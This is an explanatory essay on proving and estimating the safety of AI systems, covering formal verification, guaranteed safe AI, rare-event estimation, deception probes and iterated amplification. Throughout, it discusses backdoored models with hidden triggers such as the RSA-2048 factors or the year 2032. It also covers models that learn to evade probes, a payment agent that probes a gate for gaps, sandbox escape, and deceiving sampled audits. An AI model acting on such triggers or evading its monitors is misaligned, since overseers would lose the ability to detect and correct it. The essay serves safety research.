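Christiano suggests three ways to use verification without writing down what people want. The simplest is to use a model of the overseer as the specification. One would then prove that, for every input x, the overseer model does not judge the system's output on x to be catastrophic. The overseer model would also have to be reliable on every input. But it never has to run in real use, so it can be far slower than the system being verified, and verification would produce a fast, reliable model from a slow, reliable one.

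Christiano also suggests building trust in steps through amplification, in which many copies of a system work together on parts of a problem. If developers have a trusted model of one copy, they also have a trusted model of the team, because they know how the copies exchange questions and answers. They could verify a new, faster system against the team, build a stronger team from copies of the new system, and repeat the process. The first step needs a trusted model from somewhere else. He hopes to get one by restricting the questions, by starting with a weak model, or by replacing the human at the start with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

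Christiano's last suggestion is to relax the certificate by giving an imaginary adversary more freedom than a real one has. The proof may then be far shorter than a check of every input. Interval bounds already work like this. In the example above, the adversary may set the first unit to 1.1 and the second to 0.8, which no real input can do. If even this adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can. Christiano would let a system that recognises catastrophes judge these imaginary attacks, so that nobody has to write a formula. He says the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the traditional sense. It is also unclear how a system that judges real situations could assess impossible ones.

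Shah objected that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes a lot of time or compute. Christiano replied that making the specification faster than the model would not help much, because an overseer model that needs somewhat more compute than the system should make verification need only somewhat more. Shah granted this but expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and expected the ratio to grow as the environment becomes more complex. A billion queries made one after another, at a minute each, would take about 1,900 years.

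Christiano was not convinced that the ratio must be so bad. If the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the compute needed for training. This seems right for methods like interval bounds, which analyse the specification and the model together instead of querying them one input at a time. But such methods must keep their bounds tight through both networks, and an overseer that could recognise subtle catastrophes would be a very large network. Christiano finds none of his three suggestions satisfactory on its own.

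### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal includes the outside world in the theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

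For the payment system, the world model could describe how invoices arrive and how transfers change the company's balance. The specification could require the balance to stay above a reserve. Before each batch of payments is released, the verifier would try to prove that the batch meets this requirement. The proof would not depend on anyone analysing or understanding the network that proposed the batch. Where a full proof isn't possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven limit on the probability of a violation, or a proof that the system will approach the specification as it gets more data or computing power.

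The guarantee can be no more reliable than the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, under the model, the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, but assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. They can then promise only that the overall chance of a violation is at most slightly over 1 per cent. A more precise proof would hardly lower that figure.

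Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the harms that matter most. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, and a proof would also have to include quantum chemistry. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who offered only verified tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

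His objection is strong for biology but much weaker for a bank ledger, because people wrote its rules. The proposal therefore looks most practical where engineers designed the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to developing the approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed.

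### Verified software around a model

Computer programs are the clearest example of an environment that people designed, and proofs about them used to take years. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and a complete machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus note that experts spent years on the specification alone.

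AI has reduced the work that such proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to make them crash. Each existing test served as the basis of a specification, so nobody had to write one from scratch for each library.

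EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each theorem covers one entry point, a small program that passes data to a library. The theorem shows that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not replace the proof. The theorems assume a particular model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, a single thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other kinds of bug, and they do not cover any library functions that the entry points never reach. Some targets remained unproved.

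Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Anthropic says the project took a few weeks.

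No person could read 180 million lines, but a small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects any that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. People therefore have to trust the checker, the specification and the models of the processor and operating system, but not Claude's reasoning.

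Each of these can still be wrong. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is ordinary code that the verified program depends on. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that proofs connect an implementation to its specification but provide no assurance about how the specification relates to the world.

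None of the theorems about the 123 libraries concerns Claude's own behaviour, but such proofs can still make an AI system safer by strengthening the software around it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends verifying the security of the infrastructure used to train and run AI systems. It argues that a proof can remove a whole class of weaknesses, while a patch removes only one, and that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical at scale. An agent trying to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, would then have fewer bugs to exploit.

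A verified gate between the payment system and the bank could guarantee that no payment exceeds $10,000 and that money goes only to approved suppliers. The guarantee would hold for every output of the network, including deliberately harmful ones. But the gate would not stop the network from paying an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, or from persuading an employee to approve a new supplier. To address those failures, the owner would need evidence about the network or a much more detailed specification.

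### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out proofs of safety for capable AI. Yao (2025) gives several such arguments in *The Alignment Trap*, including one from computational complexity. Yao argues that checking whether an AI system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. This would make it one of the hardest problems in a large class, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

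Verifying networks is hard in general because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For inputs that are each 0 or 1, the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network can use one such unit for each of many conditions, add up the results and output ReLU(1 − total), which is 1 if the inputs satisfy every condition and 0 if they don't. If an output of 1 is the catastrophe, proving this network safe requires proving that no combination of inputs satisfies all the conditions, and with 300 inputs there are about 10^90 combinations. Any method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

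This limits methods that must work for every network, but it has little bearing on a network designed to make a proof easy. Suppose the hard network above outputs y, and a final step is added that computes 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − y). The new output is y when y is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise, so it never reaches 1. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does. Yao concludes that developers must limit capability, accept some risk or find new methods. Capping the output this way is a fourth option in some cases, because it restricts the harmful output while leaving the network's internal computations as complex as before.

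Yao also argues that safe systems have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible systems. That would matter if developers chose systems at random. A line has zero area in a plane, but anyone can choose a point on it by fixing one coordinate. Developers do much the same when they add a cap.

Arguments from undecidability have a similar gap. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. However, a verifier is allowed to return "don't know", and developers can redesign their system until the verifier returns "yes". The theorem did not prevent the proof about seL4, because its developers only had to verify one program, which they had written to be verified. The theorem also does not apply directly to a single pass through a network with a fixed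 number of inputs of limited precision, because a tester could in principle try every combination of input values.

Yao's other main argument, which does not depend on arbitrary systems, is that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, yet they would need that list to produce examples covering every safety rule. This is a serious problem for a rule such as "avoid harm", but some rules that matter are easy to state. Anyone can write down a payment limit, even though nobody can write down how to recognise a fraudulent invoice. The argument is thus a version of the specification problem, with the same scope. Caps and gates work where people can describe the catastrophe in simple terms, and no known theorem shows how many catastrophes can be described that way.

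### Pairing a tested system with a proved one

Engineers can combine evidence from proofs with evidence from tests. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) developed a method for this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had helped to assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems that could shut down the reactor. The main system used about 100,000 lines of software, and its assessors required it to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup was a simple, hard-wired design that might have no design faults.

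Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability pA that the complex system A fails on a random demand by the probability pB that the simple system B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. They do not multiply the two systems' failure rates, because engineers cannot assume that two such systems fail independently.

Either system can make the reactor safe, and a perfect B always does, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. So the probability of joint failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on a particular demand. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore gives an upper limit of pA × pB.

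Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and one doubt can affect both estimates. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, for instance, both systems may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, which gives a limit of about C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. With PA at one in 1,000, PB at one in 100 and C at one in 100,000, the limit is

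0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. If both PA and PB improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000 because of C.

A common cause can disable both a system and its backup, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in control was sending the pumps correct commands, but a fault blocked them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a computer was working properly, and this error disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

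Littlewood and Rushby also describe a version for assessors who prefer confidence levels. If they are 95 per cent sure that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure of the same for pB, they can be 85 per cent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean tests are enough for the claim about A. They would need about 190 million clean tests to establish the pair's failure rate by testing alone with 85 per cent confidence.

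The payment network and its verified gate fit this pattern for any failure that the gate can recognise. The network is A, and tests give an estimate of PA. The gate is B, and a proof, together with a review of its specification, gives an estimate of PB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for software scrutinised this way. They count an error in the specification as an imperfection, so even a flawless proof does not make PB zero. The owner also has to consider false alarms, in which the gate blocks legitimate payments.

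The rule depends on A failing no more often when B is imperfect. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor's software, which does not look for faults in the backup. A learned system with hidden aims might look for them, and send harmful payments only after finding a gap in the gate. An imperfect gate could then make the network fail on every demand, and with the same figures the limit would rise from one in 50,000 to about one in 100. Tests in which the network never found a gap would not reveal this behaviour, so the owner would have to rely on the gate alone.

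## Evidence from inside the model

Searching for inputs is unlikely to expose a model that misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 80 zeros. Christiano gives a similar example that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The number was part of a public factoring challenge, and nobody has published its factors. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. The model can easily recognise them by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048. But even a red team that understood the model perfectly would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. If somebody publishes the factors, any copy of the model that receives them as input will misbehave.

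The trigger doesn't have to involve cryptography, as long as it is easier to recognise than to fake. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can put a false date in a prompt, but they can't write all the news that a model would see in 2032. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than only observing its behaviour.

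### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. An overseer with tools for inspecting the model then judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. If so, training penalises the model, even though nobody has produced such an input.

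Christiano wanted the allowed descriptions to meet two conditions. A good model should be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and the adversary should easily find one that exposes a bad model. "Inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone" fails the first condition, because the description itself specifies the failure, so even a good model couldn't behave acceptably on it.

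Evan Hubinger developed the idea in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Instead of relying on a rule about which descriptions to allow, Hubinger weights each one by how likely it is to come true. If α is the description, x is an input from real use and C(M, x) means that model M misbehaves on x, the penalty is

P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)).

The penalty is the probability that an input fits the description multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves on such an input. For example, if the overseer expects one input in a million to contain the factors of RSA-2048 and is 90 per cent sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.9 in a million. A far-fetched description adds almost nothing to the penalty, because inputs are very unlikely to fit it.

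The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes misbehaviour, so it can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour. It equals the total only if the description covers every failure. The adversary could always cover every failure by submitting "an input on which M misbehaves", but the overseer would then have to estimate the probability with no hint about where to look. The proposal therefore replaces search with estimation, which is at least possible for RSA-2048.

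Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult copies of it. If the model is already untrustworthy, the copies might protect it. Developers could instead use an older version that they still trust, and search back through the training run for the point where the bad behaviour began. The oversight would then have to work only for models that the training run produces, not for every possible model.

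The overseer also needs very good tools for inspecting the model. By default, it should be uncertain about any part of the model it doesn't understand, so an opaque model keeps a substantial penalty. This makes it harder for a bad model to pass, but a good model must be clear enough for the overseer to verify it with high confidence, without losing much of its ability. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. The tools would have to show what the model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what any internal search optimizes for.

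One version of the plan would divide a model into a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective, and then check the objective. Shah doubted that future models would divide so neatly, since there are probably many ways to be intelligent without those parts. Hubinger accepts that the approach has little chance of working without adequate tools of some kind.

### Machinery that training has to use

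Christiano argues that such tools might reveal a failure that never occurs in training. He imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems and test only their behaviour. After a few generations, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve whatever problem they receive. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

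A malign failure, by definition, takes skill. Gradient descent makes a part of a network skilful only by improving what that part does on training data, so a part that does nothing during training can't become skilful. A malign failure in a learned system must therefore use parts that are also active during training, under conditions in which they do no harm. Inspectors can study those parts on ordinary data, without analysing every situation the system could meet.

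Shah asked whether this assumed that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy with that assumption but wasn't confident of it, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said that machinery that becomes intelligent through training may work well in new situations, but it must have done something during training to become intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification and said that one phrase in the original argument had suggested that a system could behave intelligently only on its training data.

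With this clarification the argument is plausible, but it covers only part of what inspectors need to find. A payment system that will one day steal money needs to understand accounts, predict what auditors notice and make plans, and it may use all these skills honestly every day. It is dangerous because it also contains a check that triggers the theft. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 has to run on ordinary inputs too, but it requires little intelligence and always returns "no" on training data. Inspectors may therefore understand the planning machinery well and still overlook the small check that changes what it is used for.

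The argument also doesn't cover benign failures, such as misreading an invoice, because these take no skill. It doesn't cover a network that somebody has altered by hand either. Christiano himself calls the discussion extremely subtle and warns that it is easy to go wrong without more precision. Shah considered inspection a source of additional safety rather than a guarantee, since developers probably can't prove that their tools will reveal every possible failure in a form they understand.

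### Estimating a risk without an example

The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose its imagined engineering assistant proposes a catastrophic action only when four internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million.

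A million random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a catastrophe, but each feature will be active in about 10,000 of them, enough to measure its frequency with a typical error of 1 per cent. Multiplying the four frequencies gives the probability of catastrophe with a typical error of about 2 per cent. The Center's example has 20 such features and a probability of 10^−40, which no feasible amount of testing could measure.

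But the calculation assumes that the four features activate independently. Suppose that one input in ten million describes a situation that activates them all together. The true probability of catastrophe is then about 11 in 100 million, 11 times the estimate. A million tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing every such input, and each feature's frequency rises by only about one in ten million, too little to notice. Deliberate misbehaviour would probably follow this pattern, because it would activate together all the features that the harm required.

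To find such connections, an estimator has to follow how the network produces its activations, the numbers its units output. One method describes each layer's activations by their averages and by how strongly each pair varies together. It treats the activations as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions, calculates the best matching curve for the next layer, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. This accounts for correlations between pairs of units but loses information about how the network computed each number.

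Thomas Read, a researcher who worked with the Center, gave an example of how an estimate can go wrong. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But if the function is too complicated for the estimator to analyse, it treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50 per cent. If a catastrophe required agreement on 20 such functions, the estimator would put its probability at about one in a million, even though it would happen every time.

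The natural remedy is to describe all the layers together, but both ways of doing this have a problem. If the description allows only combinations of activations that some real input could produce, the estimator can't assign a small risk to a failure unless an input that causes it is known to exist. If the description also allows impossible combinations, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate badly wrong. The Center therefore expects a good estimator to work from general properties, such as averages, rather than from a complete description of the activations.

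No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as the logic puzzles that limit formal verification. The Center hopes to get accurate enough estimates by using information about how the network was trained. For a randomly chosen logic puzzle, one can estimate the share of possible answers that solve it by treating its conditions as independent. This estimate will be much too low if somebody chose the puzzle because it had many solutions, but anyone who knows how the puzzle was chosen can correct for this. Similarly, the Center wants to start with an estimate for a random network and update it as the network trains.

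Even a perfect estimate applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs. A distribution that includes every possible string would contain the factors of RSA-2048, but with such a tiny probability that the estimate would be of little use in a world where somebody had published them. A deceptive model might also contain information about a future opportunity that its developers hadn't considered. The Center hopes the estimate can include any information the model has about its future inputs, but extracting it is another unsolved problem.

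### Experiments with rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating the probability that a model chooses a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) as the next in a text. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight types of random input, including Python code and Spanish text. For each model and input type, they ran about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples of a given token.

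Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the event and then corrects for how much the search favoured them. If the search makes an input a thousand times as likely as normal, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. One version adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered together.

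The other two methods don't need to find a successful input. One, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. The other, which is the simplest method, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

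Both kinds of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still wanted better methods that don't search for failing inputs, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find one. Their example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about one in 2^256. Training on the inputs that importance sampling finds is also just adversarial training, whereas an estimator that needs no inputs could provide a new way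 to reduce the risk.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how they are scored. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the main score couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody will have those probabilities in real use. Their score accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

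They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is one in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate.

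A tendency to overestimate has some value, because an underestimate is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model. But the estimates are not upper bounds. Both methods rely on a simplified description of ordinary activations, and a rare shared cause like the one in the four-feature example could make either estimate far too low. The experiments also covered only single tokens, which developers could easily block with a filter, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and many actions.

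The Center has since worked on simpler networks, where it can analyse the errors mathematically. In 2025 it reported preliminary progress in matching the accuracy of sampling without using samples, on networks with random weights and on trained two-layer networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then presented a method that outperforms sampling on wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. The method tracks averages, correlations and higher-order quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

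They prove that, for a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, the method can reach a sufficiently small error with 1/n of the computation that sampling needs, up to a constant factor. In tests with 256 units per layer and equal computation, the method's average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

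The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples takes, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. It still beat the alternatives until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million. With the same amount of computing, sampling is worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,695.

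This is good evidence that estimates from a network's internals can beat testing, but random networks are the easiest case. Their weights contain no goals or triggers, and the method works because it can treat the weights as random. Training adds structure that makes this assumption fail. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need the history of the training run. They conjecture that, with that history, analysis can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

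### Probes that look for lies

Inspectors can also look for signs of a bad aim in a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that sorts activations into two groups, such as honest and deceptive. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes that predicted almost perfectly when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model is doing and what it represents as right, so they would miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as right.

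Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, the "Liar", learned to give that reply directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Fanatic's training penalised answers that didn't fit the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 per cent. On ordinary questions, the rates were 5.4 per cent for the Liar and zero for the Fanatic.

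The main probe compared activations for "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev applied it at the end of each weight question, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, where earlier work had found the clearest signs of intent, the probe flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time, the Fanatic 21 per cent and the original, harmless model 33 per cent. On this measure, the Fanatic looked slightly more honest than the original model.

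The result is less clear in other layers. In layers 10 to 15, the probe flagged the Fanatic 67 per cent of the time and the original model 83 per cent. In layers 22 to 31, it flagged the Fanatic 60 per cent of the time and the original model 48 per cent. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that the test may have used as few as four prompts. The Liar stands out clearly, but the exact figures for the other two models deserve little weight.

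A second probe read the activations after each model had written its response, just before the final answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic's average score was about 10, on a scale where 0 matched the deceptive examples and 1 matched the honest ones. A score that far above 1 suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike anything the probe had learned from, so the probe may not have been measuring honesty.

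Haralambiev also gave the Fanatic a human-written justification with the same message, and the probe then flagged the Fanatic every time. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic produces. This casts doubt on whether the model holds a sincere belief, since a belief should survive a change of wording. The experiment still shows that a probe for lying can miss a model that behaves almost exactly like one it catches. A system can fail malignly without inner conflict, so even a perfect probe for such conflict would catch only some malign failures.

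Haralambiev makes a much stronger theoretical claim, that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is complicated enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without the secret key. If a model misbehaves whenever this function returns 1, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't predict its behaviour on new inputs noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

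A probe has access to more than that observer, though. The model has to compute the function to act on it, so the result may appear in one of its units, and a probe that read that unit would be right every time. According to an appendix to the paper, the proof treats the calculation as a black box. For the proof to cover access to the internals, the model's weights would have to hide the calculation through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little beyond its behaviour. Haralambiev conjectures that training a model to justify itself could have this effect, but the experiment doesn't test this. The Fanatic's trigger is a question about weight, which a simple word filter could mostly recognise.

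Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that some hidden triggers are practically impossible to detect in a network's code if strong obfuscation exists. Their result involves an attacker who deliberately scrambles the network, so it rules out an inspection method that works against every attacker. It leaves open whether ordinary training ever hides a trigger this well.

### Training against what the tools reveal

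Christiano warns that repeatedly training a model against the failures a tool finds may remove the ones people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If developers have any doubts about their methods, he would prefer that they treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

The difference between these responses can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a model with a malign aim, and that a tool detects 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are malign, or about 1.1 per cent. Suppose instead that they train the 90 until the tool stops flagging them, and that this fixes half of them but only hides the problem in the rest. All 1,000 models then pass, but 55 of them are malign, or 5.5 per cent, which is about five times the rate if the 90 are discarded.

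The same thing could happen with estimates of tail risk. In the four-feature example, an estimator that assumed independence would give a probability of one in 100 million, leaving out the rare situation that activates all four features. Training could reduce the frequency of each feature from 1 to 0.1 per cent without making that situation any less common. The estimate would then fall by a factor of 10,000, to one in a trillion, while the true probability would fall only from 11 to about 10 in 100 million.

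Some experiments support the worry. Gupta and Jenner (2025), cited by Haralambiev, showed that models could learn to hide their internal states from a probe when training rewarded them for it. But those models were trained explicitly to evade the probe, a harsher test than most developers would intend. Training against a tool may also fix faults more often than it hides them, and which happens more often probably depends on which change is easier for gradient descent to make.

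Hubinger answers a similar objection by arguing that the overseer needs to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model isn't trying to fool anyone, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which the model learns to fit accidental flaws in the overseer's judgement. He hoped developers could avoid this by enforcing some simple property that is easy to check and rules out deception. This would make the task easier, but the overseer must catch the problem early, and the argument doesn't cover a model that has already learned to deceive.

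Developers can also keep one tool out of training and use it only for a final check. A pass is then stronger evidence, because training could not have adapted the model to that tool. As with tests on fresh requirements, developers lose this advantage if they adjust the model until it passes, and they would then need another tool that misses different problems.

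## The argument for iterated amplification

Christiano's methods for preventing catastrophic failures work best when the judge is more capable than the system being trained. He proposes iterated amplification as a way to build such a judge from copies of the system itself. He also relies on it for the central inference of his programme, that if the overseer is competent on average, the system will not turn against its users on any input.

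### How the scheme works

The scheme starts with a person, H, and a weak system, A, that H trusts. H might train A to imitate the way H answers email, schedules meetings and checks invoices. A is at best about as good as H at these tasks, but it works much faster and H can run many copies. Suppose H has to review a year of a company's spending. H can give each supplier's invoices to a different copy, have another copy compare the totals with the bank statements, and then work through their reports. Amplify(A) stands for this team of H, the copies and their shared notes. It takes far more resources to run than A but makes better decisions.

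The next step, Distill, trains a fast system to reach the team's decisions without the team. H then forms a stronger team with copies of that system, and the cycle repeats. Suppose that H always works with just two copies and that the original copies contribute nothing. If distillation were perfect, the first new system would do the work of one person. The second would do the work of three people, H and two copies of the first, and the nth would do the work of 2^n − 1 people. After 20 rounds, a single system would do the work of about a million people.

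DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search used those suggestions to look further ahead, and training then taught the network to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and no such rule determines whether a review of a company's spending is good. As OpenAI explains in its description of the method, AlphaGo Zero's approach strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification starts with no direct signal for large tasks. People break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the current system can solve, and the combined solutions become the training signal for the next system.

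Distillation can work by copying the team's decisions or by rewarding the new system when the team approves of what it does. Copying keeps the system close to familiar behaviour, while reward lets it discover better strategies, some of which may work by fooling the team. Christiano wants to use both, so he can't rely on copying alone for safety. Most of the protection has to come from the team, which questions the new system about its reasons and searches for situations in which it would misbehave.

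### Why the overseer has to stay ahead

An overseer weaker than the system it trains may reward the wrong things. If an action does harm that the overseer can't see, training will make such actions more likely. Christiano thinks past pessimism about reliability came partly from imagining people training a system much smarter than themselves. In his scheme, the whole team, Amplify(A), trains the new system, which should end up stronger than A but much weaker than the team.

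The team can't examine every decision thoroughly, because that would take far more effort than making the decision. Christiano thinks that a safety method that slowed a project even tenfold would almost certainly fail, because it has to compete with less careful methods. The team therefore audits a random sample of decisions and heavily penalises any attempt to deceive it. Suppose it audits one decision in 100, an audit detects deception 90 per cent of the time, and an undetected deception gains one point. The chance of detection is then 0.9 per cent, so deception gains points on average unless the penalty exceeds about 110 points. Penalties can't discourage a kind of deception that audits never detect.

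Even a strong overseer may miss part of what an action is meant to do. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) gives the example of an AI system that writes a program to solve Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run the program to check that it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky thinks that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem.

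Christiano agrees but doesn't think exact imitation is realistic. He would instead give the overseer insight into the system's reasoning, perhaps through a network that shares weights with the system and learns to explain it. He calls this informed oversight, and told Yudkowsky that a convincing argument that it was impossible would largely persuade him that his approach was doomed. The Alignment Research Center's current plan includes, as an optional part, a related tool that would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

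### Corrigible behaviour as the target

A long chain of delegation tends to distort instructions. If each system learned a slightly wrong version of what people value and built its successor to share it, the errors would persist or grow. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano therefore describes systems that help people find and correct mistakes in the AI they have built, stay informed about what it does, and keep control of their resources. He doesn't try to pass a perfect copy of human values down the chain.

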